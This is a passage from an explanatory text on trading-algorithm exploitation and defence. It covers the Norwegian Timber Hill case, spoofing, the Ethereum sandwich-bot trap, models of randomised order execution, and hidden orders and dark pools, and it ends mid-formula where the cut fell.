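A ping lets its target behave as it would have anyway. Two Norwegian day traders changed how their target behaved, and spent almost two years fighting criminal charges as a result. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. The Supreme Court judgment, *HR-2012-00919-A* (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), describes what they did.

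Between November 2007 and March 2008, both men traded three Oslo shares that few others were trading. Their counterparty was usually a market-making program run by Timber Hill, a firm that specialised in automated trading. Each man noticed independently that the program raised its bid and ask whenever someone bought from it and lowered both whenever someone sold to it, no matter how few shares were traded. Larsen later said that a handful of trades had been enough to work out how the program behaved, Information Age reported.

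Each man would buy a fairly large block of shares at the program's normal price and then make a series of small purchases. The program raised its quotes after each one. When its bid had risen far enough, he sold everything back to it. The program lowered its quotes as he sold, so the last shares fetched less than the first, and he occasionally lost money overall. The men also used the method in reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price.

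The scheme worked because the program moved its quotes as far after a purchase of a few shares as after a large one. Moving the price therefore cost little, while the profit grew with the size of the block. This should be much harder in an ordinary market, where price impact usually grows with the size of an order and other traders will offer shares when the price rises for no good reason. Few others traded these shares, and the men usually finished within a few minutes, before anyone could interfere.

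Prosecutors charged them with 72 instances of market manipulation, which had brought in about 399,000 kroner (around $70,000) before brokerage fees. Their trading had set off automatic alarms in the Oslo exchange's surveillance system, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange suspended trading in one of the shares because its price was swinging widely. In *Robotsaken*, a presentation on the investigation, Kjøde (2010) reports that the exchange examined well over 100 cases. In most of them, three member firms accounted for 80 to 90% of the share's trading volume.

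In October 2010 Oslo's district court convicted both men, gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and ordered them to forfeit 270,000 kroner between them. An appeals court acquitted them a year later. In May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

All five Supreme Court judges agreed that the men had done what the wording of the law forbids. The small purchases gave a misleading signal of demand for the shares and produced an artificial price. The price lasted only briefly, but the EU's highest court had already ruled that a share price could be artificial even if someone held it at that level for a single second.

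The judges disagreed about an unwritten exception for conduct that the legislature never meant to punish. Some exception is clearly needed. Judge Webster, who wrote the lead opinion, gave the example of an investor who sends only small orders to hide how much they want to buy. Read literally, the law might treat those orders as a misleading signal about demand, and so forbid what every execution algorithm does.

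The majority held that the exception also covered Larsen and Veiby. Expert witnesses had testified that people in the market generally accepted such behaviour. The men had traded openly, told no lies and taken real risks, and they were too small to do much harm. They had also helped remove an inefficiency, because Timber Hill stopped its program from moving its prices after every trade. Webster added that a firm might sensibly choose a simple program and accept occasional losses to people who work it out, if a better program would cost more than those losses. She was reluctant to make it a crime for other investors to adapt to a pattern programmed in advance, but wrote that she had reached her conclusion with some doubt.

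Judge Tønder, dissenting, saw no legitimate purpose in creating a false price only to profit from it. If the men had wanted to expose a flaw, they could have reported it to the regulator. He also rejected the comparison with outwitting a careless human trader, who would soon notice the losses and adjust. The program would repeat its mistake until the people responsible found out, and meanwhile everyone else in the market saw false prices. The head of derivatives at a Norwegian bank had complained to the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's own products.

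Tønder seems right about why the scheme lasted so long, even if one disagrees with his view of the law. The ruling didn't settle whether people were now free to manipulate a market when the other party was a robot. Knudsen (2012), the prosecutor who had lost the case, raised that question in the presentation *Robotsaken* and pointed to the majority's doubts, the two dissents and a new EU regulation on market abuse.

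### Orders meant to be cancelled

Larsen and Veiby made real trades and sometimes lost money on them. A spoofer tries to cause the same kind of reaction with orders that never trade.

Many programs compare the waiting bids with the waiting offers, because the balance between them helps predict the price. That balance was one of the public clues that predicted large trades in Korajczyk and Murphy's Canadian data. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply can exploit this by posting a large order to sell. Programs that treat the order as a sign of coming sales then lower their prices. The spoofer buys from one of them and cancels the large order before anyone trades with it.

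Congress banned spoofing in US futures markets in 2010. Michael Coscia was the first person convicted under the ban. His programs placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017. Execution algorithms and market makers also cancel most of their orders, so the number of cancellations was weak evidence by itself. The case depended on Coscia's intent, and the design of his programs was important evidence that he never wanted the large orders to trade.

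European law also covers orders that algorithms place. *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, a decision by Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, to impose a fine, quotes a rule against orders that make it harder for others to identify genuine ones. The rule applies only if the orders also have a manipulative effect, such as giving a misleading signal. An execution algorithm that splits and varies its orders also makes its investor's plans harder to read, but all its orders are genuine offers to trade.

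A program could protect itself from spoofing by ignoring waiting orders, but it would then lose useful information about the price. Vulnerability to spoofing is harder to fix than the flaw in Timber Hill's program, because a program is usually right to react to waiting orders.

### Inputs crafted for a learned model

A program that learned to forecast prices from past data may react to accidental patterns as well as real ones. Someone who knows the accidental patterns could change the program's forecast with orders that no human trader would notice. Machine learning researchers call an input altered to mislead a model an adversarial example.

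Suppose a model looks at the number of shares waiting at 40 different prices. It multiplies each number by a weight and forecasts a rise if the total is above zero. At the moment the total is −0.3, so the model forecasts a fall. Because of chance patterns in the training data, ten of the prices have weights of 0.04 per 100 shares. Adding 100 shares at each of those ten prices raises the total by 0.4, to 0.1, and the model now forecasts a rise. If 100,000 shares were already waiting, the extra 1,000 would mean almost nothing to anyone else. (These numbers are invented too.)

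Researchers have built attacks of this kind in simulations, against models that forecast prices from order-book data. In a live market, the attacker would have to discover the target model's weights or guess them by training a similar model. Other traders might trade with the planted orders, or the book might change before the target reads it. A successful simulation is only limited evidence that anyone could make money this way. The attack would probably also count as spoofing if the attacker meant to cancel the orders.

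Even a simple program that has learned nothing from data can have such a blind spot. Timber Hill's program effectively did not factor in the size of a trade, and two people discovered this by trading against it from home.

### Baiting bots on Ethereum

On Ethereum, a blockchain where people trade digital tokens, an anticipator can often see a purchase coming instead of having to infer it. Transactions wait in a public queue until a computer called a validator adds them to the chain in a batch. BTC-Echo's *Ethereum* explains that programs called sandwich bots search this queue for large purchases. A bot buys the same token just before the large purchase and sells it just afterwards, when the price has gone up. Some users avoid the bots by sending their transactions privately.

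The bot's first purchase would lose money on its own, so all three transactions must run in the right order. Bots bundle them and send them through an intermediary called a relay. The relay normally keeps a block's contents secret until the validator has signed a commitment to publish the block unchanged.

In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, used this routine against the bots. They posted eight transactions as bait when a validator they controlled was due to propose the next block, and several bots prepared to trade around them. The brothers' validator then sent the relay a defective signature. The relay didn't check it properly and released the block's contents, but the rest of the network rejected the block as invalid, which gave the brothers time to publish another. The new block kept the bots' purchases but replaced the brothers' bait purchases with large sales.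 The bots bought the brothers' tokens at inflated prices and were left holding almost worthless tokens.

The brothers made about $25 million. The network fined their validator 1 ETH, a unit of Ethereum's currency then worth about $1,800, according to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial*.

The trap depended on both the bots' predictability and a flaw in the relay's software. The brothers could rely on the bots to take the bait, but if the relay had kept the block secret, the bots would have made their usual profit at the brothers' expense. Other people have set traps for these bots too. Protos' *Code is Law* links to a report that a bot called JaredFromSubway.eth lost $7.5 million to a honeypot, a trap that looks like an opportunity for profit.

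US prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money, among other crimes. The trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict because the jury could not agree, DL News reported. At a later hearing, prosecutors argued that replacing a purchase with a sale was deceptive, and the defence replied that the bait contained no promise about the order of transactions in the block, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*.

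On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the victim's decision, and she ruled that prosecutors hadn't proved one. The brothers promised the bots nothing by posting the bait, and posting a transaction in the public queue is not an agreement to be sandwiched. The defective signature was not enough either, because the relay never checked the false parts and so could not have acted on them.

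Prosecutors also hadn't shown that a validator's signature is a promise to publish a valid block. The signature might only commit the validator to propose the block or pay a penalty, according to *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's account of the ruling. Clarke relied on an earlier case in which another judge threw out the fraud conviction of Avraham Eisenberg, who had manipulated prices on the crypto exchange Mango Markets and then withdrawn more than $100 million from it.

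Clarke did not approve of what the brothers had done, or decide whether it broke some other law. She described Ethereum as a highly adversarial environment with no terms of use and without the safeguards of a regulated market. A similar trick on a stock exchange might well end differently, since exchanges have rules and manipulating a price can be illegal even without a false statement. But after her ruling and the Norwegian case, the owner of a predictable program has little reason to count on criminal law for protection.

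### When testing pays

All these methods depend on the target continuing to react in the same way. They are profitable only if exploiting the reaction earns more than it costs to learn. A longer-lasting reaction makes a profit more likely, because the firm can spread the cost of its tests over more trades.

Clark-Joseph extends the model of test orders to include a probability τ that the sellers' mood is redrawn between the test and the main trade. With the earlier figures and a main trade of 100 contracts, the expected gain from testing falls from 3.4 price steps to 3.4 − 8τ. The gain reaches zero when τ is 0.425, and above that the firm does better not to test.

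Increasing the main trade from 100 contracts to 1,000 raises the break-even value of τ only to about 0.49. The cost of the test is trivial at that size, but if τ is above 0.5, the test result goes out of date so often that the main trade loses money on average. A target that changes its behaviour often enough can therefore make testing unprofitable even for a rival who can test almost for free.

Timber Hill's program reacted in the same way for more than four months, so Larsen and Veiby could use what they learned from a few trades to profit dozens of times.

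## Randomising orders as a defence

An investor who doesn't want rivals to learn from its orders can randomise part of each one. But the investor then trades amounts it would not otherwise have chosen. Whether the protection is worthwhile depends mainly on what rivals could have learned without the randomness.

### Insiders who must disclose their trades

The theory grew out of research on company insiders, such as directors who buy shares in their own firm. Regulations require them to disclose these trades afterwards. A director with good news may want to buy in several steps, but disclosing one purchase may make the price jump before the next.

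*Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) extends Albert Kyle's 1985 model to analyse this problem. In Kyle's model, one trader knows what a share is worth. Others, called noise traders, buy and sell for unrelated reasons such as needing cash. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at the share's expected value given that total. The informed trader profits because the market maker cannot tell their orders from the noise traders' orders. Disclosure removes this cover by revealing each of the informed trader's trades soon after it happens.

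Yang and Zhu report that under disclosure, the insider uses a mixed strategy in the only equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing just their own strategy. The insider adds random amounts to its trades, so the public can't tell how much of a disclosed purchase reflects news. Sometimes the random amount outweighs the news and the insider sells a share that it expects to rise. Huddart and colleagues call this dissimulation and distinguish it from manipulation.

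Disclosure still makes prices reflect the news sooner than in Kyle's original model, and the insider earns less. A 2013 paper by Buffa, which Yang and Zhu discuss, found that disclosure may instead make prices less informative if the insider dislikes risk, because the insider then trades much more cautiously.

### Yang and Zhu's model

Unlike insiders, investors don't publish their orders, but back-runners may detect them. Yang and Zhu therefore replace public disclosure with private detection by J competing back-runners. They treat the model as one trading day, divided into a morning and an afternoon.

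In the simplest version, a single investor knows f, the gap between the share's true value and its opening price. Her morning order is

x₁ = β₁ × f + z

β₁ is the number of shares she buys for each dollar of the gap, and z is deliberate noise, a random number that averages zero. If she follows a pure strategy, z is always zero.

After the morning order has traded, each back-runner sees it with an error:

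signal = x₁ + ε

Each back-runner's error ε is independent of the others. In the afternoon the investor trades again, the back-runners also trade, and the market maker again sets the price from the total of all orders.

The back-runners know β₁ and the typical size of z, so the defence doesn't rely on keeping the rule secret. In the guessing game in the opening section, a rival who saw the trader's draw before guessing won every time. Here, the back-runners may see the morning order perfectly, but they still can't tell how much of it is f and how much is z.

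The investor knows z, and she uses it in the afternoon. If z made her buy too much in the morning, the back-runners will overestimate the share's value and buy too much themselves. She then buys less than she otherwise would, or sells to them.

### Why a pure strategy fails against an accurate rival

Suppose z is always zero and the back-runners see the morning order perfectly. They can divide it by β₁ to get f exactly. Suppose also that in the afternoon the share is still $1 below its true value. If only the investor knew this, she would do best to buy until the price had risen by 50 cents, earning 50 cents a share. With ten equally well-informed rivals, the combined buying raises the price by about 92 cents, so she earns about 8 cents a share on one-sixth as many shares, which is 1/36 of the profit. The market maker reacts less to each order when more informed traders are present, but even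 allowing for this, her profit falls to about a twentieth of what she would earn alone.

She could protect some of this profit without randomising, by trading less in the morning. But the temptation to deceive the back-runners rules out a pure strategy. If they trusted her morning order, she could sell a few shares of an undervalued company. They would read the sale as bad news and sell in the afternoon, and she could buy cheaply from them. When their signals are accurate, the gain from a bigger deception grows faster than its cost.

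Back-runners who understood this would stop trusting the order. The model therefore reaches equilibrium only when the investor adds enough noise to the order, and the back-runners discount it enough, that the investor expects the same total profit from every possible morning order. If the back-runners' signals are poor, they already discount what they see, so deceiving them earns too little to be worthwhile and the investor can use a pure strategy, without randomising.

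### How much noise the investor adds

The amount of noise depends on how many back-runners there are and how well they see. Let θ be the variance of a back-runner's error divided by the variance of noise trading. If noise trading is the same in the morning and the afternoon, Yang and Zhu's equations for a single investor become

D = 1 + 4θ/J + ((J + 2 + 4θ)/(J + 1))²

variance of the order due to information = 1/D

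variance of the order due to deliberate noise = (J − 4θ)/(J + 2 + 4θ) − 1/D

Both variances are measured in units of the variance of noise trading. With one back-runner and a perfect signal, J = 1 and θ = 0, so D = 1 + 1.5² = 3.25. Information contributes 0.308 to the morning order's variance and noise contributes 0.333 − 0.308 = 0.026, or about 8% of the total. With ten back-runners who have perfect signals, D is 2.19, information contributes 0.457 and noise contributes 0.377, so noise's share rises to about 45%.

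The table extends this arithmetic, which follows from the paper's equations but does not appear in the paper. The dollar amounts use Yang and Zhu's baseline, in which a $1 share typically moves 1.9% a day and noise trading has a standard deviation of one million shares in each half of the day.

| Back-runners | Noise as share of morning order's variance | Chance that the morning order goes the wrong way | Investor's daily profit | Back-runners' combined profit |
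|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | $16,600 | $0 |
| 1, perfect signal | 8% | 9% | $12,200 | $3,500 |
| 10, perfect signals | 45% | 23% | $12,900 | $1,100 |
| 10, error as large as noise trading | 24% | 16% | $12,900 | $1,800 |

With ten perfect back-runners, the investor starts the day by selling an undervalued share, or buying an overvalued one, almost a quarter of the time. This misdirection still doesn't restore the profit she would make if nobody were watching. Less than a third of what she loses goes to the back-runners. Noise traders keep the rest, because the market maker moves the price less in response to each order.

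With ten back-runners, the investor stops adding noise once the standard deviation of the back-runners' error reaches about 1.2 times that of noise trading. The investor therefore still adds noise when rivals' typical error is as large as all the noise trading in the market. Yang and Zhu conclude that randomisation is likely in practice as well as possible in theory. They chose ten back-runners to match the Swedish data on high-frequency traders, but their conclusion depends on the size of the error, which they say is hard to observe.

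Adding noise to the morning order also helps the investor more when more of the noise trading happens in the afternoon. If the standard deviation of noise trading is twice as large in the afternoon as in the morning, added noise makes up about 79% of the morning order's variance with ten perfect back-runners, up from 45%. The investor can then hide better and profit more in the afternoon, and so has more to lose by revealing f early.

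### Why better detection can lower profits

Ten back-runners with perfect signals earn less in total than ten with very poor signals. When the signal error is as large as noise trading, each earns about 66% more than with a perfect signal. Yang and Zhu, who hadn't expected this result, prove that when signals are nearly perfect, making them less accurate raises profits if there are enough back-runners. Four are enough if noise trading is equal in both halves of the day.

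The main reason is that the investor responds to better detection by adding more noise, which every back-runner then copies. When this noise, z, is positive, all ten back-runners buy too much, and only the investor knows it. Competition makes this worse because together the back-runners push the price up before any of them can buy much.

Each back-running firm has reason to invest in detection, even though the group would be better off with less of it. If one firm secretly improved its own signal, the investor wouldn't respond, and the firm would earn at least as much as before. Profits fall when the whole group improves and the investor knows it.

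Yang and Zhu also show that the investor can gain when her rivals detect her orders more accurately, though the effect is very small in the baseline. Her profit against ten back-runners stays between about $12,800 and $12,900 a day as the standard deviation of their error rises from zero to that of noise trading. Randomising her orders protects her well against further improvements in detection, but she still loses more than a fifth of her profit by being detected.

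Yang and Zhu caution that the model is simple. It has only two periods, and the noise traders trade the same amounts whatever the price. They would have preferred a model in which orders run for many periods, but found no way to solve one.

### When averaging beats randomising

Campbell and Nutz (2026), in *Randomization in Optimal Execution Games*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, several traders each have shares to buy or sell by a deadline, and every trade moves the price by an amount that fades over time. Earlier researchers had shown that some games of this kind have no equilibrium in pure strategies, and others had asked whether random schedules would restore one, as they do in many games. Campbell and Nutz prove that they would not, because a trader can always lower their expected cost by replacing a random schedule with its average, which is a fixed schedule.

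Suppose a trader must buy 200 shares over two hours, and each purchase costs the square of its size. Buying 100 shares in each hour costs

100² + 100² = 20,000

If the trader instead tosses a coin and buys all 200 in one of the two hours, the cost is

200² = 40,000

whichever way the coin falls. On average the coin-tosser also buys 100 shares in each hour, but pays twice as much.

The difference is smaller if the first purchase still affects the price when the second is made. If half the effect remains, buying 100 shares in each hour costs 30,000. The two plans cost the same only if the effect doesn't fade at all. The exact formula for the cost matters less. If cost grew with purchase size to the power 1.5, as the square-root impact law would imply if it applied to each purchase separately, the large purchase would still cost 41% more than two small ones whose effects didn't overlap.

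Rivals' trades also move the price, but they don't change this result. In Campbell and Nutz's model, each rival affects a trader's expected cost only through the average of its schedule. Rivals likewise respond only to the trader's average schedule, so randomising around that average doesn't change how they trade.

The proof also helps to explain why the trader in the early-or-late guessing game needed to randomise. That trader had to buy everything at once. If the trader could split the order, and the loss were proportional to the number of shares bought at the time the rival guessed, buying one-third early and two-thirds late would cost 3.33 every day, the same as the average cost of the best random strategy. A real parent order is easy to divide, so splitting it already provides some of the protection that a coin toss would.

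### What the rivals can learn

The traders in Campbell and Nutz's model know from the start what their competitors intend to trade. They also see what the price would have been if none of them had traded. They don't see each other's random draws, or the actual price after everyone's trades have moved it. Rivals therefore learn nothing from a trader's orders, so noise in those orders doesn't conceal any information from them.

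If this explains the disagreement, noise should also become useless in Yang and Zhu's model once the back-runners stop learning, and it does. Yang and Zhu prove that when the error in the back-runners' signals is large enough, the only equilibrium of the kind they study is in pure strategies, so the informed trader adds no noise. With unlimited error, the model becomes Kyle's, where the informed trader has no use for noise.

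Letting rivals watch the orders may not be enough to make noise useful. Campbell and Nutz consider a version where traders also see the actual price, and so can work out the combined effect of everyone's trades by comparing it with the price that would have prevailed without those trades. They argue that this would in effect be a game of full information, where they see no reason to expect randomisation to help either. They make this argument in a remark and don't prove it as a theorem, but it is persuasive, because rivals who already know a trader's plans have little to gain from seeing them carried out.

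The two papers disagree because Yang and Zhu's investor knows something that her orders would reveal, while Campbell and Nutz's traders have no such secret. A real execution algorithm usually has one, since rivals don't know how much it still has to buy. Once they work that out, adding noise may only raise the algorithm's costs. Neither model quite fits an ordinary pension fund, which may have no special information about the share but must buy a fixed amount that others don't know.

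Campbell and Nutz also point out that real traders see the actual price but not what it would have been without the trades. Traders could therefore learn something about a rival's activity, though perhaps not much when prices are volatile and each trade has a small effect. Campbell and Nutz leave that case to future research.

### Faster rivals, and rivals who sell the shares back

Yang and Zhu's back-runners trade only when the investor does. Xu and Cheng (2024), in *Trading Large Orders in the Presence of Multiple High-Frequency Anticipatory Traders*, let HFTs trade between the investor's two orders as well. All the HFTs buy ahead of an expected purchase. When it arrives, some keep buying and hold on to their shares, while others, which Xu and Cheng call round-trippers, sell to the investor to avoid ending up with a position.

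The investor always adds noise to her orders when the HFTs hold their shares and have precise signals, however many HFTs there are. Because these HFTs are faster than Yang and Zhu's back-runners, she adds more noise against them, and she keeps adding it when their signals are less precise.

Round-trippers do less damage because they supply shares when the investor wants them. If there are no more than three HFTs, all of them round-trippers, and enough other fast traders are active, the investor does best with a pure strategy (no randomising), even if the round-trippers detect her order perfectly. With enough fast noise trading, round-trippers can leave her better off than she would be without them.

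Xu and Cheng advise investors to randomise when they face more than three HFTs, whatever those HFTs do with their shares. That advice assumes the HFTs have reasonably accurate signals. In the same paper, the investor again has no reason to add noise against round-trippers whose signals are poor enough. The results also come mostly from numerical solutions of the model for up to ten HFTs, so the threshold of three depends on the chosen settings and might differ in a real market.

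Better signals can lower rivals' own profits, and this takes fewer rivals when they are fast. It takes only two HFTs that hold their shares, compared with four traders in Yang and Zhu's model. The investor can begin to gain from the rivals' accuracy when there are three such HFTs, compared with six traders in Yang and Zhu's model. If few other fast traders are active, two or more HFTs with accurate signals may also earn less than slower back-runners would, because they raise each other's trading costs and lead the investor to add more noise.

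### Noise in an execution algorithm

In these models, the noise can turn a purchase into a sale. A broker who has to buy shares for a client usually wants to avoid selling any, so the broker's program has to vary other things. Yang and Zhu suggest irregular sizes, intervals and trading speeds. Xu and Cheng cite evidence from Brogaard and colleagues (2022) that institutions also use several brokers to limit what leaks out about their orders.

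Varying the size of orders moderately should add little to the cost. Suppose a program has to buy 10,000 shares in five slices, and each slice again costs the square of its size. Five equal slices of 2,000 cost 20 million in total. Slices of 1,600, 2,400, 1,800, 2,200 and 2,000 cost 20.4 million, or 2% more. Buying all 10,000 shares at once, at a random moment, would cost 100 million. The extra cost grows with the square of the variation, so doubling every deviation from 2,000 would make the total 8% higher than with equal slices. Campbell and Nutz are right that any noise adds to the cost in this setting, but a small amount adds so little that even modest protection could justify it.

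Random timing mainly adds risk, not expected cost. Suppose a share typically moves 2% in a day of six and a half hours, and its price is as likely to rise as to fall at any moment. A program that buys once at a random time in each of five hours will typically miss the time-weighted average price by about 14 basis points, in either direction. That is about twice the average implementation shortfall that Beason and Wahal measured. If the program instead buys once at a random second in each of the 300 minutes in those five hours, the typical miss is about a quarter of a basis point. Randomising therefore adds very little risk for a program that trades often, but much more for one that makes a few large trades.

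A program that needs shares from several exchanges can also randomise the order in which it visits them. If it always goes to the same three exchanges in the same order, a fast observer who sees the first trade knows where the next will be. If the order is random, the observer has to guess between the two remaining exchanges and is right half the time. But the program will sometimes start at an exchange with a worse price or fewer shares. It also has less freedom to choose the order where rules protect the best displayed price, as they generally do in the United States.

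Unpredictable orders may also drive away traders who would otherwise take the other side. *The Effects of High-Frequency Anticipatory Trading* (Xu and Cheng, 2023) cites several studies in which predictable orders attracted such traders and moved the price less. In one of them, by Brøgger, less predictable orders moved the price more when the anticipating traders were supplying liquidity. Anyone designing a program that adds noise therefore has to consider whether the traders watching it are more likely to compete with it or to trade with it.

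None of these methods hides the direction of trading, because purchases still outnumber sales, as in the earlier example of random timing. An investor who finishes before the imbalance becomes obvious may need no other defence. One who trades for several days will probably reveal the direction unless the program also hides some of its orders or trades more slowly.

### Why some trading still follows the clock

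If random timing is so easy to add, it is surprising that Aquilina and Ysusi found strong clock patterns in UK trading in 2013. These patterns are for the market as a whole, so they don't show how many execution algorithms ran on fixed schedules. But news releases are unlikely to explain why orders bunched at the start of each second.

Some of the traders running these programs may have had little reason to hide. A fund that buys a small amount to match an index has no private information to protect and may finish before anyone notices. Some traders may prefer busy moments because there are more people to trade with. Others may have used software that started its tasks exactly on the second, without considering that an observer could learn the pattern.

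### Auctions that end at a random time

Sometimes the exchange itself supplies the randomness. In a periodic auction, an exchange collects orders for a while and then executes them together at the single price that lets the most shares trade. Mastrolia and Xu (2024), in *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design*, show that a strategic trader does best to arrive just before the auction closes, when the trader knows the most about others' orders and can move the price the most. If the trader misjudges the share's value, the late order also pushes the price away from that value.

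An uncertain closing time makes waiting risky. Suppose an auction can close at any moment in a 30-second period, each equally likely. A trader who gets an order in gains $100, plus $5 for every second spent watching the other orders first. (These numbers are invented.) If the auction always closed at the end of the period, the trader would wait until the last moment and gain about $250. With a random close, waiting t seconds brings an expected gain of

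(1 − t/30) × (100 + 5t)

This peaks at about $104 when t is 5 seconds. If each second of watching were worth $3 or less, the trader would do best to submit the order before the random period began.

Exchanges already randomise the length of some auctions. According to Mastrolia and Xu, the London Stock Exchange adds a random period of 30 seconds to its opening and closing auctions. The exchange operator Cboe randomises the whole length of its periodic auctions, which can close at any point from 0 to 100 milliseconds after they open.

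A drawback of the random close is that honest traders face the same risk of missing it as strategic ones. Mastrolia and Xu propose combining it with a fee that rises the later a trader arrives, and show that the two measures improve prices in their model. They warn that the findings may not carry over directly to real auctions, which have their own rules about how long they last and whose orders take priority.

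## Hiding orders, or announcing them

Randomising an order makes it harder for observers to interpret. An investor may also try to hide the order from rivals, and trading venues offer several ways to do this. Some large funds instead announce what they will buy and when. Which policy is cheaper depends mainly on why the investor is trading and how many others want to take the other side.

### Orders that show little or nothing

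An iceberg order displays only part of its size. An investor who wants to sell 10,000 shares at $20.02 might display 500. When someone buys those, the exchange displays another 500 from the hidden reserve, and so on until none are left. But hiding shares usually gives the investor a worse place in the queue, because displayed orders at the same price trade before the hidden shares, and each new slice joins the back.

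An iceberg becomes easier to spot as it trades. If the book shows 500 shares and somebody buys 800 at that price, at least 300 were hidden. If another 500 appear immediately after every trade, an observer can guess that they all come from one seller. Some exchanges therefore let investors randomize the displayed size.

A dark pool displays no orders and typically matches buyers with sellers at the midpoint between the best bid and ask on the exchanges. If those are $20.00 and $20.02, both sides trade at $20.01, and each gets a price one cent better than by trading immediately on an exchange. The pool has to report the trade publicly afterwards, but not the orders still waiting. An investor may wait a long time, because potential counterparties can't see the order.

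About half of US share trading now happens off the exchanges. Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026) reports that off-exchange trading made up 50.6% of volume in 2025, up 3.61 percentage points from 2024. In July 2026 it was 50.1%, according to Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026), and the brokerage Rosenblatt reported a rise of 0.39 points in August.

Dark pools account for only a minority of this trading. Apollo's *More equity trading volume is now off-exchange* (2025) notes that the total also includes negotiated trades and trades that brokers internalise by filling customers' orders themselves. A personal web page, *Off-Exchange Flow Bifurcation*, calculates from regulatory and exchange data that about three-quarters of off-exchange volume in the first half of 2025 took place outside alternative trading systems, the legal category that includes dark pools. Those systems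 therefore handled about 13% of all US share trading, though this figure is only a rough guide because the calculation is unofficial.

### Choosing who may trade with a hidden order

Hidden orders are still vulnerable to pinging, since a small test order will trade with them. A minimum fill size prevents this. If a hidden seller won't trade fewer than 5,000 shares, a ping for 100 shares won't reveal the order. The prober could send an order for 5,000 instead, but if the price then fell by five cents, it would lose $250 rather than the $5 it would lose on 100 shares.

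The seller also turns away genuine buyers who want fewer than 5,000 shares, and many do, because other investors' algorithms split their orders too. In August 2026, block trades made up only 5.70% of US volume during the trading day, by Rosenblatt's count. A high minimum therefore protects an order partly by making it less likely to trade.

Some orders instead trade only with certain types of counterparty. In April 2026 Cboe introduced a hidden order on one of its exchanges that trades only with orders from retail investors. This excludes high-frequency traders' pings, but also pension funds' orders.

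Private routing offers similar protection from Ethereum's sandwich bots. The user sends a transaction to a private service instead of the public queue, and the service passes it to firms that assemble blocks. The public first sees the transaction in a finished block, when it is too late for a bot to buy ahead of it. However, the transaction may take longer to go through, because only the firms that received it can include it. No authority counts Ethereum's private transactions, so outsiders estimate the number by looking for transactions that reached a block without appearing in the public queue. Their estimates depend on how much of the queue they were watching.

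Many HFTs also chose to trade anonymously once Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges allowed it in 2014. Until then, public records had named the exchange members behind trades, which exposed HFTs more than the investors they traded around. Van Kervel and Menkveld explain that the four institutions they studied weren't members, so the records showed only their brokers' names, while the HFTs were members and appeared under their own names.

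### The venue can see the order

All these methods hide an order from other traders, but the venue's operator still has to know about it. Two SEC cases show what can go wrong.

Pipeline Trading Systems ran a dark pool for large orders and told clients it would match them with other investors. In 2011 the SEC found that a trading firm owned by Pipeline had filled the great majority of the orders. The affiliate tried to predict whether clients were buying or selling, traded in the same direction elsewhere, and then took the other side of their orders in the pool. Clients who came to Pipeline to escape order anticipation were therefore likely to trade with a Pipeline-owned firm that was anticipating their orders. Pipeline paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

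The brokerage ITG ran a dark pool called POSIT and supplied execution algorithms. In 2010 it set up a secret trading desk, known internally as Project Omega, and gave it live data on clients' orders. In one strategy, the desk identified clients whose orders ITG's algorithms were handling, opened a position on the public exchanges, and closed it by trading with those clients in POSIT. It also made sure that their orders were set to trade aggressively there, so that it could earn the whole spread. In 2015 ITG admitted wrongdoing and paid $20.3 million.

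This problem is older than electronic markets. Van Kervel and Menkveld point out that brokers on trading floors handled their clients' orders personally. The rules forbade brokers to trade on what they learned, but they could tip each other off, which made the ban very hard to enforce. An investor who doesn't trust brokers needs a way to use one without revealing the whole order.

### Disguising an order from the broker

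Yuen, Syverson and colleagues, in *Intention-Disguised Algorithmic Trading*, propose placing both buy and sell orders through several brokers, so that no broker knows the net amount. Suppose an investor sells 300,000 shares through broker A and buys 400,000 through broker B, a net purchase of 100,000. A sees B's trade in the public record, but doesn't know whether A's own client made it, or whether B's client was buying or selling. As far as A can tell, the investor may have sold 300,000 shares in all, sold 700,000 or bought 100,000.

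A can consider three possibilities in turn, but more orders make this much harder. Four orders of 100, 200, 400 and 800 shares, each either a purchase or a sale, can produce 16 different net positions, from selling 1,500 shares to buying 1,500. An investor who wants to buy 300 shares buys 800 and 100 and sells 400 and 200. An observer who sees only the sizes learns nothing about the net position, because the sizes are always the same. Each further order, twice as large as the last, doubles the number of possible positions.

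This protection doesn't depend on keeping the method secret. Yuen and colleagues require their strategies to work even against rivals who know that the investor is using them. But the broker who handles the order for 800 shares learns whether the investor is buying or selling overall, because the other three orders add up to only 700 shares, too few to reverse it. Splitting the trading into equal pieces avoids this. If some brokers then share what they know, they learn only about their own part of the total. The investor can also trade through several registered traders without the brokers knowing that they have the same owner.

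The weakness is that observers can usually infer from the public feed whether a buyer or a seller initiated a trade. Yuen and colleagues acknowledge this and expect other people's trading to provide some cover. The method is also expensive, since the investor in the example pays the spread on 1,500 shares to end up with 300. They think the cost may sometimes be reasonable if the spread is narrow or the share price high. A regulator might also object that buying and selling the same share through different accounts can amount to wash trading if the orders are matched with each other.

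### The case for announcing an order

An investor with no private information may not need to hide its orders. In *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, Admati and Pfleiderer (1991) find that announcing the size of an order in advance typically lowers such an investor's trading costs, though other traders could gain or lose. Other traders learn from the announcement that the order isn't based on private information, and potential counterparties have time to prepare.

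Kyle's model, in which a market maker can't tell informed orders from noise trading, shows where the first benefit comes from. In its one-period version, the market maker moves the price for each share ordered by

λ = σᵥ ÷ (2σᵤ)

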